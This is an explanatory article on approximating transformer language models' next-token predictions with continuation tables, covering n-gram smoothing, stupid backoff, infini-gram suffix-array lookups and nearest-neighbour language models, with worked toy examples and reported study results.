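# Approximating a transformer's next-token predictions with tables of what followed similar text in training

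## Next-token prediction and the idea of a continuation table

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. Chatbots produce their answers this way, one piece of text at a time. Nearly all of them use a type of neural network called the transformer, which learns to make these predictions from a very large body of text, its training data.

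A much simpler way to predict the next word is to find where the same words occur in the training data and count what followed them. A list of such counts is a continuation table. A transformer computes its prediction using millions or billions of learned numbers, called parameters, while a table only needs looking up, yet the two often give similar predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how similar, using transformers with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters trained on children's stories and Wikipedia. Those models were small even for 2024, so the results may not carry over to large ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on language processing, put the current range at under a billion to many trillions of parameters, with trillions to tens of trillions of words and word-parts in the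 training data.

### Tokens, contexts and transformers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be shorter. The context is the sequence of tokens before the one to predict, and the next-token distribution is the set of probabilities a model gives to all possible next tokens. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the context "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and every other token a smaller value. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats.

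A transformer computes the distribution through a stack of layers. Each token position starts as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the numbers at "dog" can reflect the "tired" before it. Nguyen describes attention as a "soft context-selection mechanism" because it gives some earlier tokens much weight and others almost none. The feed-forward layers then transform the numbers at each position separately, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025). A final step turns the numbers at the last position into probabilities.

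Training repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average penalty over positions in the training data. The penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and large when it is near 0.

### Counting what came next

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts the last token of such a run from the n − 1 tokens before it, by counting. For a context $C$ and a candidate next token $t$, the estimate is

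$$P(t \mid C) = \frac{\text{count}(C \text{ followed by } t)}{\text{count}(C)}$$

Strictly, the denominator should count only occurrences of $C$ that are followed by another token, which is how Nguyen writes it. The difference matters only when $C$ falls at the end of a text.

A toy corpus illustrates the arithmetic. It has eight sentences, built around an example phrase from Nguyen, and each sentence counts as a separate document.

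| Sentence | Times in the corpus |
|---|---|
| the tired dog slept | 2 |
| the tired dog barked | 1 |
| the brown dog barked | 2 |
| the furry dog barked | 1 |
| the dog ate | 1 |
| a tired cat slept | 1 |

The context "the tired dog" occurs three times. "Slept" follows it twice and "barked" once, so the estimates are 2/3 and 1/3. The one-token context "dog" occurs seven times, with "barked" after it four times, "slept" twice and "ate" once. These rows and a few others make up part of the continuation table for the corpus:

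| Context | Occurrences | slept | barked | ate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tired dog | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| the brown dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the furry dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 |

Dogs in general mostly barked, but tired dogs mostly slept. The longer context includes the tiredness, but its row is based on three occurrences instead of seven. The row for "the furry dog" is based on a single sentence, so the table gives "barked" a probability of 1.

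There is good reason to expect a transformer's predictions to be somewhere near these fractions, because the cross-entropy loss for any context is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed proportions. For example, in the three places where "the tired dog" is the entire context, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "slept" a probability of 2/3 and "barked" 1/3. That loss is about 0.64 (using natural logarithms). If the model instead gave the proportions for "dog", the average loss would be about 1.02. If it gave "slept" a probability of 1, the loss would be infinite because "barked" occurs once. Nguyen points out that the pull towards the counts is stronger for contexts that occur more often in the training data.

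In real training, a transformer rarely receives "the tired dog" on its own. The three tokens usually come at the end of a long passage that differs nearly every time, so the loss never directly trains the model to match the proportions that follow the short phrase alone. Nguyen tested how much this matters in the simplest case, a context of one token, by training one transformer in the ordinary way and another in which each position could attend only to itself. The restricted transformer's predictions ended up much closer to the table of what follows each single token. Both transformers matched the table better for more common tokens.

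The counting idea is much older than the transformer. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated written English as a random process in which each symbol depends on the ones before it, and built a series of approximations using increasingly long contexts. The first drew letters with equal probability. Later ones used the actual frequencies of letters, then of pairs and triples of letters, and the last drew each word according to how often it follows the previous word in English. This produced stretches such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which Shannon considered not at all unreasonable. He observed that his samples generally stayed coherent over about twice the range of context used to generate them.

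Frequency tables for letters and words already existed in print, but Shannon found it easier to do without them. He opened a book at random and wrote down a letter, turned to another page, read until he met that letter again, and wrote down the one after it. He repeated this with each new letter, turning to another page each time. For the word samples he did much the same with words. This amounts to sampling from a continuation table without writing the table out. Someone who opened the toy corpus at random and read until they met "dog" would find "barked" next about four times in seven. Shannon stopped at pairs of words because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

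He also proved that if the true probabilities of the language are known, the average uncertainty about the next symbol never rises when the context grows by one symbol. In principle, then, a table with longer contexts is at least as good as one with shorter contexts. Longer contexts also help in practice, at least when the contexts are short. In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report results for n-gram models built from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave a reader just as uncertain, was 962 with no context, 170 with one word of context, and 109 with two.

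### Two measures of agreement

Judging whether a table matches a transformer requires a way to compare their next-token distributions. Researchers in this field mostly use two measures.

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which two predictors give the same most likely token. At a single position it is normally 1 or 0, but ties can produce fractions. Nguyen scores ties by dividing the number of top tokens that the two distributions share by the number that are top in at least one of them. If "slept" and "barked" tie for first in one distribution and "barked" alone leads in the other, the score is 1/2.

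Total variation distance uses all the probabilities. For distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t} |p(t) - q(t)|$$

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. It is also the amount of probability that would have to move from some tokens to others to turn one distribution into the other.

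Compare the rows for "the tired dog" and "dog". The most likely token is "slept" in the first and "barked" in the second, so top-1 agreement is 0. For the distance, the three differences are

- slept: |2/3 − 2/7| = 8/21
- barked: |1/3 − 4/7| = 5/21
- ate: |0 − 1/7| = 3/21

which add up to 16/21. Half of that is 8/21, or about 0.38.

The rows for "the brown dog" and "dog" both have "barked" on top, so top-1 agreement is 1. But the distance between them is 3/7, about 0.43, which is larger than the distance between "the tired dog" and "dog". Judged by top-1 agreement, "dog" is a perfect stand-in for "the brown dog" and a useless one for "the tired dog", even though it is a slightly better stand-in for "the tired dog" when judged by distance. A single percentage of agreement can therefore hide how much the rows differ.

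Nguyen chose total variation distance over the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure in machine learning, for practical reasons. The divergence can be infinite when one distribution gives a token some probability and the other gives it none, and continuation tables contain many zeros. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. Total variation distance is the same in either order and never exceeds 1, so a few positions with very poor matches cannot dominate an average over thousands.

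### Why no table can be complete

The toy table has no row for "a brown dog" because that sequence never occurs in the corpus. Both counts are zero, so the estimate is undefined. A transformer still returns a distribution for this context. A common remedy for missing rows is backoff, which uses a shorter context ("brown dog") when the longer one does not occur.

With real text the gaps are overwhelming. Nguyen's main experiments used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated with GPT-4, which comes to 480 million training tokens. The vocabulary has 32,678 token types. The longest contexts in his tables are seven tokens, and the number of different seven-token contexts is

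$$32{,}678^7 \approx 4 \times 10^{31}$$

A text of 480 million tokens contains at most 480 million distinct seven-token sequences, so a table built from it can cover at most about one in $8 \times 10^{22}$ of the possible seven-token contexts.

That comparison is a little unfair, since most of the $4 \times 10^{31}$ combinations are gibberish that no story would contain, and only about 22,800 of the token types occur in TinyStories. But even this smaller vocabulary allows about 520 million two-token contexts, more than the number of tokens in the training data. Sensible text also soon becomes too long to have an exact precedent. Jurafsky and Martin argue that the entire web would be too small to give good counts for whole sentences, because people keep producing new ones. In their example, Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 tokens and 29,066 distinct types, which allow about $7 \times 10^{17}$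 four-word sequences. Only six continuations of "It cannot be" appear in the plays and poems, so a model that generates from such a table soon starts to reproduce Shakespeare's lines.

A table restricted to contexts that did occur is possible, though it can be large. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Infini-gram* that the counts of all five-token runs in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes of disk. They describe the table's size as growing almost exponentially with run length. This can only be true of short runs, since a corpus never contains more runs of a given length than it has tokens. Nguyen relies on that ceiling when he stores every run up to the length he needs. Engineering can therefore solve the storage problem, but more disk space can't supply a count for a phrase that never appears in the corpus.

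Nguyen trained transformers on sequences of 2,048 tokens, but even a passage of modest length from held-out text (text kept out of training and used only for testing) usually won't appear exactly in the training data. A table that matches the transformer's predictions on such a passage must therefore use less than the full context, so somebody has to decide which tokens to keep.

### Description and mechanism

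Suppose a transformer trained on the toy corpus gives "slept" a probability of 2/3 and "barked" 1/3 after "the tired dog". The table row matches this output exactly and is therefore a descriptive approximation, which means it reproduces outputs without a claim about how the network produces them. A mechanistic claim is about the steps and stored information inside the network. One such claim is that the parameters store the continuations of "the tired dog" as a unit and attention retrieves them. A rival claim, also consistent with these probabilities, might be that the network has learned separately how "tired" and "dog" each affect the probabilities, and combines the two effects.

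Nguyen says explicitly that he offers only description, though he distinguishes it from explanation slightly differently. In his terms, a description finds some rule that fits each prediction after the fact, whereas an explanation must say in advance which rule will fit and why. An explanation of this kind could still be wrong about the steps inside the network, so it claims less than a mechanistic account would. How far matching outputs count as evidence about those steps is disputed.

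## Tables that match the exact preceding words

The simplest continuation tables use contexts of one fixed length. A 5-gram table, for example, looks up the last four tokens and ignores everything earlier. According to *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij et al., 2024), n-gram models were the best language models for nearly three decades, until neural networks overtook them.

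Even when the table has a row for the preceding words, that row may contain a zero for the token that actually comes next. In the toy corpus, both sentences about a brown dog end in "barked", so "slept" has a probability of zero after "the brown dog". If a test text contains "the brown dog slept", the table gives the whole text a probability of zero, which makes the perplexity infinite.

### Smoothing

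Smoothing moves some probability from continuations that occurred to continuations that didn't. The simplest way is to add a small number λ to every count:

$$P(t \mid C) = \frac{\text{count}(C \text{ followed by } t) + \lambda}{\text{count}(C) + \lambda V}$$

where $V$ is the number of different tokens in the vocabulary. The toy corpus has ten. With λ = 1, the probability of "barked" after "the brown dog" falls from 1 to 3/12, and each of the other nine words gets 1/12, so "the" becomes as likely as "slept". After "the sleepy dog", which isn't in the corpus, every word gets 1/10, as if the word "dog" made no difference. Jurafsky and Martin show the same damage in a real corpus of 9,332 restaurant queries, where adding one to every count lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. A smaller λ does less harm, but they report that it still works badly for language modelling.

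Label smoothing, a common technique for training neural networks, pulls every prediction slightly towards equal probabilities for all tokens. Malagutti and colleagues derive a formal link between it and adding λ to the counts. If a transformer is trained with label smoothing, its loss is lowest when it predicts smoothed proportions instead of the raw ones.

Better smoothing methods use shorter contexts. Interpolation takes a weighted average of the rows for several context lengths, with weights chosen on held-out text. With equal weights on the rows for "the brown dog" and "dog", "barked" gets a probability of 11/14, "slept" 1/7 and "ate" 1/14, which is much more sensible than 1/12 for every word.

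Katz smoothing (1987) leaves large counts alone and reduces small ones. It gives the freed probability to continuations that never occurred, in proportion to how likely they are after a shorter context. The Good–Turing rule sets the size of the reductions. Under this rule, the runs that never occurred should together get a probability equal to the share of all runs that occurred exactly once. The toy corpus contains seven four-word runs, counting repeats, and three of them occur only once, so 3/7 of the probability should go to four-word runs that aren't in the corpus.

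### Stupid backoff

These adjustments become expensive with very large corpora. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, introduced a cheaper method for models with up to 300 billion n-grams from up to 2 trillion tokens. They named it stupid backoff. It gives each candidate token a score:

$$S(t \mid C) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{count}(C \text{ followed by } t)}{\text{count}(C)} & \text{if } C \text{ followed by } t \text{ occurs} \\[2ex] 0.4 \times S(t \mid C') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

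where $C'$ is $C$ without its first token. If the token doesn't occur even after the last word of the context, the score falls back on the token's share of the whole corpus, again with a penalty of 0.4 for each step.

For "the sleepy dog", the calculation shortens the context twice, to "sleepy dog" and then to "dog". The score for "barked" is 0.4 × 0.4 × 4/7, or about 0.09. "Slept" gets about 0.05 and "ate" about 0.02. For "the brown dog", "barked" gets the full score of 1 because that phrase occurs, but "slept" and "ate" still get 0.05 and 0.02 by backing off. These scores add up to more than 1, so they aren't probabilities. They can rank the candidates, but a researcher would have to rescale them before measuring their total variation distance from a transformer's predictions.

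The method is crude, but Brants and colleagues found that as the training data grows, its quality approaches that of Kneser–Ney smoothing, long considered the best available.

### Infini-gram: using the longest match

All of these methods start from a maximum context length, usually four tokens. Liu and colleagues removed that limit. Their infini-gram model makes each prediction as follows:

1. Count how often the entire context occurs in the corpus.
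2. If it never occurs, drop the first token and count again. Repeat until the remaining tokens occur at least once. They are the longest suffix (the longest run of tokens at the end of the context) that is in the corpus.
3. Count which tokens followed that suffix, divide by the number of times it occurs, and return the result as the next-token distribution.

In symbols, for a context of $m$ tokens $w_1 \dots w_m$,

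$$P_\infty(t \mid w_1 \dots w_m) = \frac{\text{count}(s \text{ followed by } t)}{\text{count}(s)}, \qquad s = w_{m-k+1} \dots w_m$$

where $k$ is the largest number for which $s$ occurs in the corpus. The order of the match is $k + 1$, because it includes the predicted token. A match of order 7 therefore uses six tokens of context.

Here are some lookups in the toy corpus, none of which has an exact row for the full context:

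| Context | Longest suffix in the corpus | Occurrences | slept | barked | ate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sleepy dog | dog | 7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| a brown dog | brown dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the old tired dog | tired dog | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| the tired old dog | dog | 7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 |

The lookup predicts "barked" after "the sleepy dog". Someone who knows that "sleepy" means roughly the same as "tired" would probably expect "slept", but "sleepy" isn't in the corpus and the lookup can't connect the two words. Jurafsky and Martin call this a basic weakness of n-grams, which can generalise from training text to new text only when the words are identical. The last two rows of the table show a related weakness. "The old tired dog" and "the tired old dog" mean the same thing, but in the second phrase "old" stands between "tired" and "dog", so the match stops before reaching "tired".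 Some of Nguyen's lookups can skip a word in the middle of a context, but infini-gram can only drop words from the front.

Infini-gram shortens the context only when the context itself never occurs, while stupid backoff also shortens it when a particular continuation is missing. In infini-gram, all candidate tokens therefore share a single row, and their probabilities add up to 1 without discounting. However, tokens that never follow the context still get a probability of zero, as "slept" does after "the brown dog", which is why Liu and colleagues don't calculate a perplexity for infini-gram on its own.

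### Counting with a suffix array

Instead of a written-out table, infini-gram stores the corpus itself, together with a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that starts there. For the toy corpus, sorted alphabetically and without the marks between sentences, the list has 31 entries, one for each token. The positions where "dog" occurs are all next to each other:

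| Entries | Text that starts at these positions |
|---|---|
| 10 | dog ate |
| 11–14 | dog barked |
| 15–16 | dog slept |

The block for "dog" has 7 entries, one for each occurrence. The block for "dog barked" is inside it and has 4 entries, so the probability of "barked" after "dog" is 4/7.

A program can find each end of a block by repeatedly halving the list. It checks the middle entry, works out which half contains the end, and repeats the process on that half. With 1.4 trillion entries, about 40 steps are enough to find each end. The length of the phrase hardly affects the time. On a corpus of that size, Liu and colleagues counted runs of 5 tokens and runs of 1,000 tokens in about 19 milliseconds each. The program can also find the longest suffix quickly by halving the range of possible lengths, because if a run of tokens occurs, every shorter run at its end must also occur.

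The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its place in the sorted list. Liu and colleagues indexed four public collections totaling 5 trillion tokens, which takes 35 terabytes at this rate. The index for the 1.4-trillion-token collection took about two days to build on one machine with 128 processors. It takes up 10 terabytes, about a third of what they estimated for a table of five-token runs alone, though it covers runs of every length. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) describes a later version that needs a twelfth of the storage. Liu and colleagues used it to index 83 terabytes of text, including web pages collected between January and July 2025.

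### How well the longest match predicts human writing

Liu and colleagues tested infini-gram on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, including web pages, books, computer code and emails. The lookup corpus was the Pile's training portion, which has 360 billion tokens. They took 50 held-out documents from each source and cut each document to 1,024 tokens. At each position, they checked whether infini-gram gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5. This is stricter than requiring that token to be the most likely one, although they say the difference is small.

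Infini-gram correctly predicted the next token of human-written text at 47% of positions, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same corpus. The comparison didn't include a transformer, so the 47% doesn't measure how often the table matches a transformer's predictions.

Matches had a median order of 7 and a mean order of 9.1. More than 90% of positions had a match of at least order 5, so the 5-gram model usually found its full context of four tokens. Its lower score must therefore come mainly from ignoring the tokens before those four.

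Infini-gram was more reliable with longer matches, agreeing with the human text over 75% of the time when the order was 16 or more. Agreement also reached 75% at positions where the corpus had only one continuation. These made up more than half of all positions, so agreement at the rest was at most about 19%. Part of the reason is that agreement requires the human text's token to have more than half the probability, and when a row contains several different continuations, often no token does. The number of times the matched suffix occurred made little difference, which is surprising because a single occurrence seems like weak evidence.

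Infini-gram was good at completing common phrases, words split into several tokens (such as "hippopotamus"), and names that had already begun (such as "Trinity College" after "Tr"). It was much worse at predicting the first token of a name, which often depends on a fact from earlier in the text.

Liu and colleagues also compared infini-gram with Llama-2, a family of transformers with 7 to 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. They recorded the probability that these models gave to each token of the same human-written test documents. Infini-gram tended to be right more often where Llama-2 gave the actual token a high probability, but the relationship was loose. In over 20% of the cases where Llama-2 gave the actual token almost no probability, infini-gram gave it a probability above one half. When this happens, the total variation distance between the two predictions must be around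 0.5 or higher.

They also mixed the two, by taking a weighted average of infini-gram's probabilities and the transformer's. If the transformer's predictions already contained everything useful in the table, mixing would not improve them. These are the results on the Pile's test text, with only the Pile as the lookup corpus:

| Transformer | Parameters | Pile as training data? | Perplexity alone | Perplexity when mixed | Improvement |
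|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | No | 14.61 | 9.93 | 34% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | Yes | 8.61 | 7.36 | 16% |
| GPT-J | 6.7 billion | Yes | 6.51 | 5.85 | 12% |
| Llama-2 | 70 billion | Unknown | 4.65 | 4.20 | 12% |

The improvement is how far mixing lowers the transformer's perplexity toward a perfect score of 1, as a share of the original gap. Llama-2 splits text into different tokens, so its perplexities aren't comparable with the others. GPT-Neo gained about half as much as GPT-2, a model of similar size. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-Neo had already learned from the Pile. But GPT-Neo and GPT-J still gained something from a table of their own training text, so their predictions must miss some of the information in it.

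The mixture had better perplexity but did not generate better text. In preliminary experiments, infini-gram sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which made the generated text digress.

### Keeping the test text out of the table

All these figures depend on the test documents being absent from the lookup corpus. If the corpus contains a copy of a test document, infini-gram can match the whole context to that copy and reproduce the next token every time. Removing such documents from the corpus before the test is called decontamination.

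Liu and colleagues removed a document if at least 80% of its 13-token runs also appeared in the test text. This removed about 1.3 million of the Pile's 211 million documents, or 0.6%. Code from GitHub had the largest share removed, 5.3%, presumably because programmers often copy each other's code.

This filter can miss contamination because the 80% refers to the document in the lookup corpus. A long web page that reproduces a short test document among a lot of other material will stay in. It is also unclear what should count as contamination. Liu and colleagues point out that an identical sentence might be a leak or a quotation of the kind that turns up naturally in new text.

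To check whether leaks explained their results, they repeated the mixing experiment on Wikipedia articles created between April and August 2023, after both of their lookup collections were complete. The improvement for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 was between 0% and 6%, depending on the month, compared with 23% on the Pile's test text using the same lookup collections. The drop suggests that 23% is too optimistic for new text, but it doesn't prove that leaked text inflated the earlier result, because Wikipedia is only one kind of writing. A method that chose the weights separately for each token raised the improvement on the new articles to between 3% and 20%.

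Decontamination creates a small mismatch between the table's training text and that of the transformer it is meant to approximate. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, but the filtered table lacks 1.3 million of the Pile's documents.

### Agreement with text that transformers generate

Liu and colleagues also compared infini-gram's predictions with text generated by transformers. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a held-out Pile document and let it continue up to the document's original length. The models were Llama-2 in three sizes, GPT-J, and GPT-Neo in three sizes from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They then tested infini-gram's prediction of each generated token against the same pass mark of 0.5.

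Overall agreement was about as high as for human text. It was higher for GPT-Neo and GPT-J than for Llama-2, probably because the first two were trained on the lookup corpus. Meta has not disclosed Llama-2's training data, so a mismatch between Llama-2 and the table could mean that the model departs from its training text or that its training text differs from the lookup corpus.

Choosing tokens more randomly generally led to shorter matches and lower agreement. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Temperature sampling picks at random from the model's distribution after making it sharper or flatter, and nucleus sampling picks at random from only the most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling gave match lengths closest to those of human text, while greedy decoding gave longer matches than human text. Larger models had slightly longer matches and higher agreement, which Liu and colleagues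 interpret as a sign that larger models memorise more and are more likely to copy.

Greedy decoding is the most informative case here because every generated token is the transformer's top choice, so a table's agreement with greedy text is close to its top-1 agreement with the transformer. However, this covers only contexts that the transformer mostly generated itself, and a table could do better or worse on contexts written by people.

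In the greedy results, agreement went up and down sharply as matches got longer, instead of rising steadily as it did with random sampling. For the smallest Llama-2 model, it dropped at orders 20, 24, 28 and 32. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was related to how transformers encode token positions, but did not test the idea.

### Tables built from a model's own training data

In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill et al. (2024) avoided some of the uncertainty about Llama-2 by studying the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public. They measured how many of the token sequences in generated text never occur in the training data. Sequences of more than four tokens were new less often in Pythia's text than in human text, but shorter sequences were new more often. Larger models and less random decoding both made the text less novel, in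 line with the results for infini-gram. The models also predicted the ends of sequences better when those sequences were more frequent in the training data.

Another model with public training data is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *Shades of Zero* (2025) compares language models on descriptions of impossible and inconceivable events. As a baseline, it uses an infini-gram table built from 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma, the collection OLMo was trained on, so a difference between OLMo's results and the table's can't be due to different training text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also compares several models with tables built from their own training data. For each model, it counts runs of one to five words, turns the counts into scores with stupid backoff, and correlates the logarithms of these scores with those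 of the model's probabilities.

Correlation is a looser test than agreement between whole distributions. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses the rank correlation between infini-gram's outputs and a language model's, which is 1 if both put the same items in the same order. The stupid-backoff scores for "barked", "slept" and "ate" after "the sleepy dog" are 0.16 times infini-gram's probabilities, but their rank correlation with those probabilities is 1 because the order is the same.

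Studies using different tables have also found opposite trends with model size. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), the rank correlation between Pythia's probabilities and 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Infini-gram's agreement with generated text instead rose with model size. These results could both be right if larger transformers make more use of distant context, since their predictions would then be closer to those of a table that matches long contexts and further from those of a table that uses only the previous four words. But the studies differ in more than context length, because the 5-gram scores came from Wikipedia, which is only a small part of Pythia's training data.

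## Tables searched by learned similarity

A nearest-neighbour table can match "the sleepy dog" with "the tired dog", which exact matching can't do. Each context is stored as a vector, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from it, and predicting the next token involves finding stored vectors close to the new context's vector. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, in *Generalization through Memorization*, and most later work builds on it. They aimed to improve a transformer's predictions, not to approximate them, so most of the evidence is about how well the method predicts human writing.

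### From stored vectors to a prediction

The method needs a transformer that has already finished training.

1. Run the transformer over the training text once. At each position, save its vector for the context (the key) together with the token that came next.
2. For a new context, compute the vector in the same way and find the $k$ stored vectors nearest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues used $k$ = 1,024.
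3. Give each of these neighbours a weight that shrinks with its distance. Add up the weights for each next token and divide by the total.
4. Mix the result with the transformer's own prediction.

In symbols, the third step is

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(t \mid C) = \frac{\sum_{i \in N,\; t_i = t} e^{-D(x_i,\, f(C))}}{\sum_{i \in N} e^{-D(x_i,\, f(C))}}$$

where $N$ is the set of neighbours, $x_i$ and $t_i$ are the stored vector and next token of neighbour $i$, and $f(C)$ is the vector for the new context. $D$ is the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. A token that followed none of the neighbours gets a probability of zero. The fourth step is

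$$p(t \mid C) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(t \mid C) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(t \mid C)$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the transformer's own distribution and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a transformer has learned from other text that "sleepy" and "tired" have similar meanings, and after "the sleepy dog" it gives "slept" a probability of 0.7 and "barked" 0.3. Exact matching here uses the row for "dog", which is at a total variation distance of 0.41 from this prediction. A similarity search with $k$ = 3 might find the three occurrences of "the tired dog". They have the same vector, so they get equal weights, and the table gives "slept" 2/3 and "barked" 1/3, which reduces the distance to 0.033.

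The weights matter when some neighbours are less relevant. With $k$ = 5, the search might also return the two sentences about the brown dog, at a squared distance of 3 compared with 1 for those about the tired dog. Each tired-dog sentence has a weight of about 0.37 and each brown-dog sentence about 0.05, so "slept" still leads with a probability of 0.61 after normalisation. If all five sentences counted equally, "barked" would lead with 3/5.

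The final mixture is a poor test of how well the table approximates the transformer, because it includes the transformer's own predictions. Its distance from the transformer is always $\lambda$ times the table's distance, so with $\lambda$ = 0.25, even a useless table would produce a mixture within 0.25 of the transformer. Only the unmixed table's distance measures how well stored continuations match the transformer.

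The mixture works well for improving predictions, though. Khandelwal and colleagues used a transformer with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, which has 103 million training tokens from Wikipedia. Letting it search this training text lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 18.65 to 16.12. In another experiment, they trained a transformer on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and let it search 3 billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a transformer trained on all 3 billion.

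Tables searched by learned similarity take a lot of storage. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, needed about 300 gigabytes for 150 million tokens, or around 2,000 bytes per token, compared with 7 bytes per token for Infini-gram.

### The computation that the table borrows

The search finds "the tired dog" only because the transformer gives the two phrases similar vectors. An n-gram table needs only the text, but looking up a context in a nearest-neighbour table requires first running the transformer on it. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to replace the transformer with a table.

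Searching these tables also requires running nearly all of the transformer. In the 16-layer model that Khandelwal and colleagues used, the search key is the vector that enters the feed-forward part of the last layer. By that point, the model has completed all 16 attention steps and 15 of the 16 feed-forward steps, so the table replaces only the last feed-forward step and the conversion to probabilities.

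*From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) attaches a trained memory to a transformer. The memory takes its input from the same place in the last layer, and it has no attention of its own because, here too, the transformer's vector already carries the information from earlier tokens.

Borrowing this much from the transformer also makes a close match less informative. After computing the key, the transformer processes each position separately, so it should make nearly the same prediction for two contexts with nearly the same key. The table averages what followed these neighbouring contexts in training. Any transformer whose probabilities are about right for such groups of contexts will be close to the table, whether or not it stores continuations, so a close match would largely be a check on the transformer's accuracy.

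Taking the vectors from a different network would make the comparison less circular, but a neural network would still determine which contexts are alike. A neural network also determines this in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), which smooths each context's next-token distribution using contexts with nearby vectors, much as older methods use shorter contexts. It doesn't search for individual tokens at prediction time.

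The borrowing looks more favourable if, as Khandelwal and colleagues suggest, recognising similar contexts is easier than predicting the next word. An English speaker can tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" should have nearly the same continuations without knowing the title of a single novel. If a transformer is much better at recognising similar contexts than at predicting the next word, a table could take over the prediction and do it better. That would be a finding about how the work divides between the two tasks, but it would leave the similarity judgement, and so most of the network, unexplained.

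### Separating the stored text from the search key

A nearest-neighbour table could help because of the text it stores or because of the vectors, or keys, used to search it. Changing the key while keeping the text fixed is one way to separate the two effects. Khandelwal and colleagues tried six vectors from different points in the last layer as keys. Perplexity on their validation text was 17.96 without a table, 17.14 with the worst key and 16.06 with the best, so the best key gave more than twice the improvement of the worst. Using an ordinary n-gram model in place of the similarity search lowered perplexity by only about 0.2 from 17.96.

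Xu and colleagues did the opposite and removed the stored text. They trained a second output layer, which turns one of the transformer's vectors into probabilities using a single learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. They then mixed its predictions with those of the original transformer, which had 268 million parameters and a perplexity of 21.75 on its own. These are the perplexities of the mixtures:

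| Mixed with the transformer | Vector from before the last feed-forward step | Vector from after it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour table | 19.10 | 21.10 |
| Second output layer, no stored text | 20.35 | 20.69 |

Xu and colleagues found that, with the earlier vector, the second output layer achieves 55% of the table's improvement without looking up any continuations. Much of the gain therefore comes from reading the transformer's internal state at a second point. The rest seems to require the stored text. Giving each token up to nine learned vectors instead of one didn't close the gap, while perplexity kept falling almost linearly as the table grew from 5% of the training text to all of it.

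The right-hand column shows results for the later vector, which the transformer uses to make its prediction. With this vector as the key, the table of 150 million stored continuations does worse than the small trained layer, so storing that many continuations is evidently not much use without a suitable key.

Memorisation doesn't explain the remaining gain well. Khandelwal and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each trained a transformer until it had nearly or completely memorised the training text, then mixed its predictions with those of the original. This lowered perplexity by 0.1 and 0.02 points respectively. Mixing two separately trained transformers lowered perplexity much more, to 18.94, slightly below the best result with a table. But adding a table still improved mixtures of several transformers, so a table isn't just a substitute for a second model.

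Large tables use approximate search because comparing a new vector with every stored one is slow. Surprisingly, approximate search also gives better predictions. When Xu and colleagues used the true nearest neighbours and exact distances instead, perplexity rose from 19.17 to 19.74. They suspect that the errors in approximate search stop the table from fitting its training text too closely.

*On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training* (2023) proposes another reason searching old training text helps. It uses an invented dataset, Macondo, to study over-specification, where the training text contains more detail than the prediction needs. Models trained on such text, even GPT-3.5 Turbo, failed to apply what they had learned when the extra detail was missing.

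### Where the table and the transformer disagree

As with infini-gram, the improvement from mixing is a sign that the table and the transformer disagree. Xu and colleagues also calculated that perplexity would fall from 21.75 to about 14 if someone who knew the correct next token could choose, at each position, whichever of the two gave it the higher probability. The two must therefore often give quite different probabilities to the correct token.

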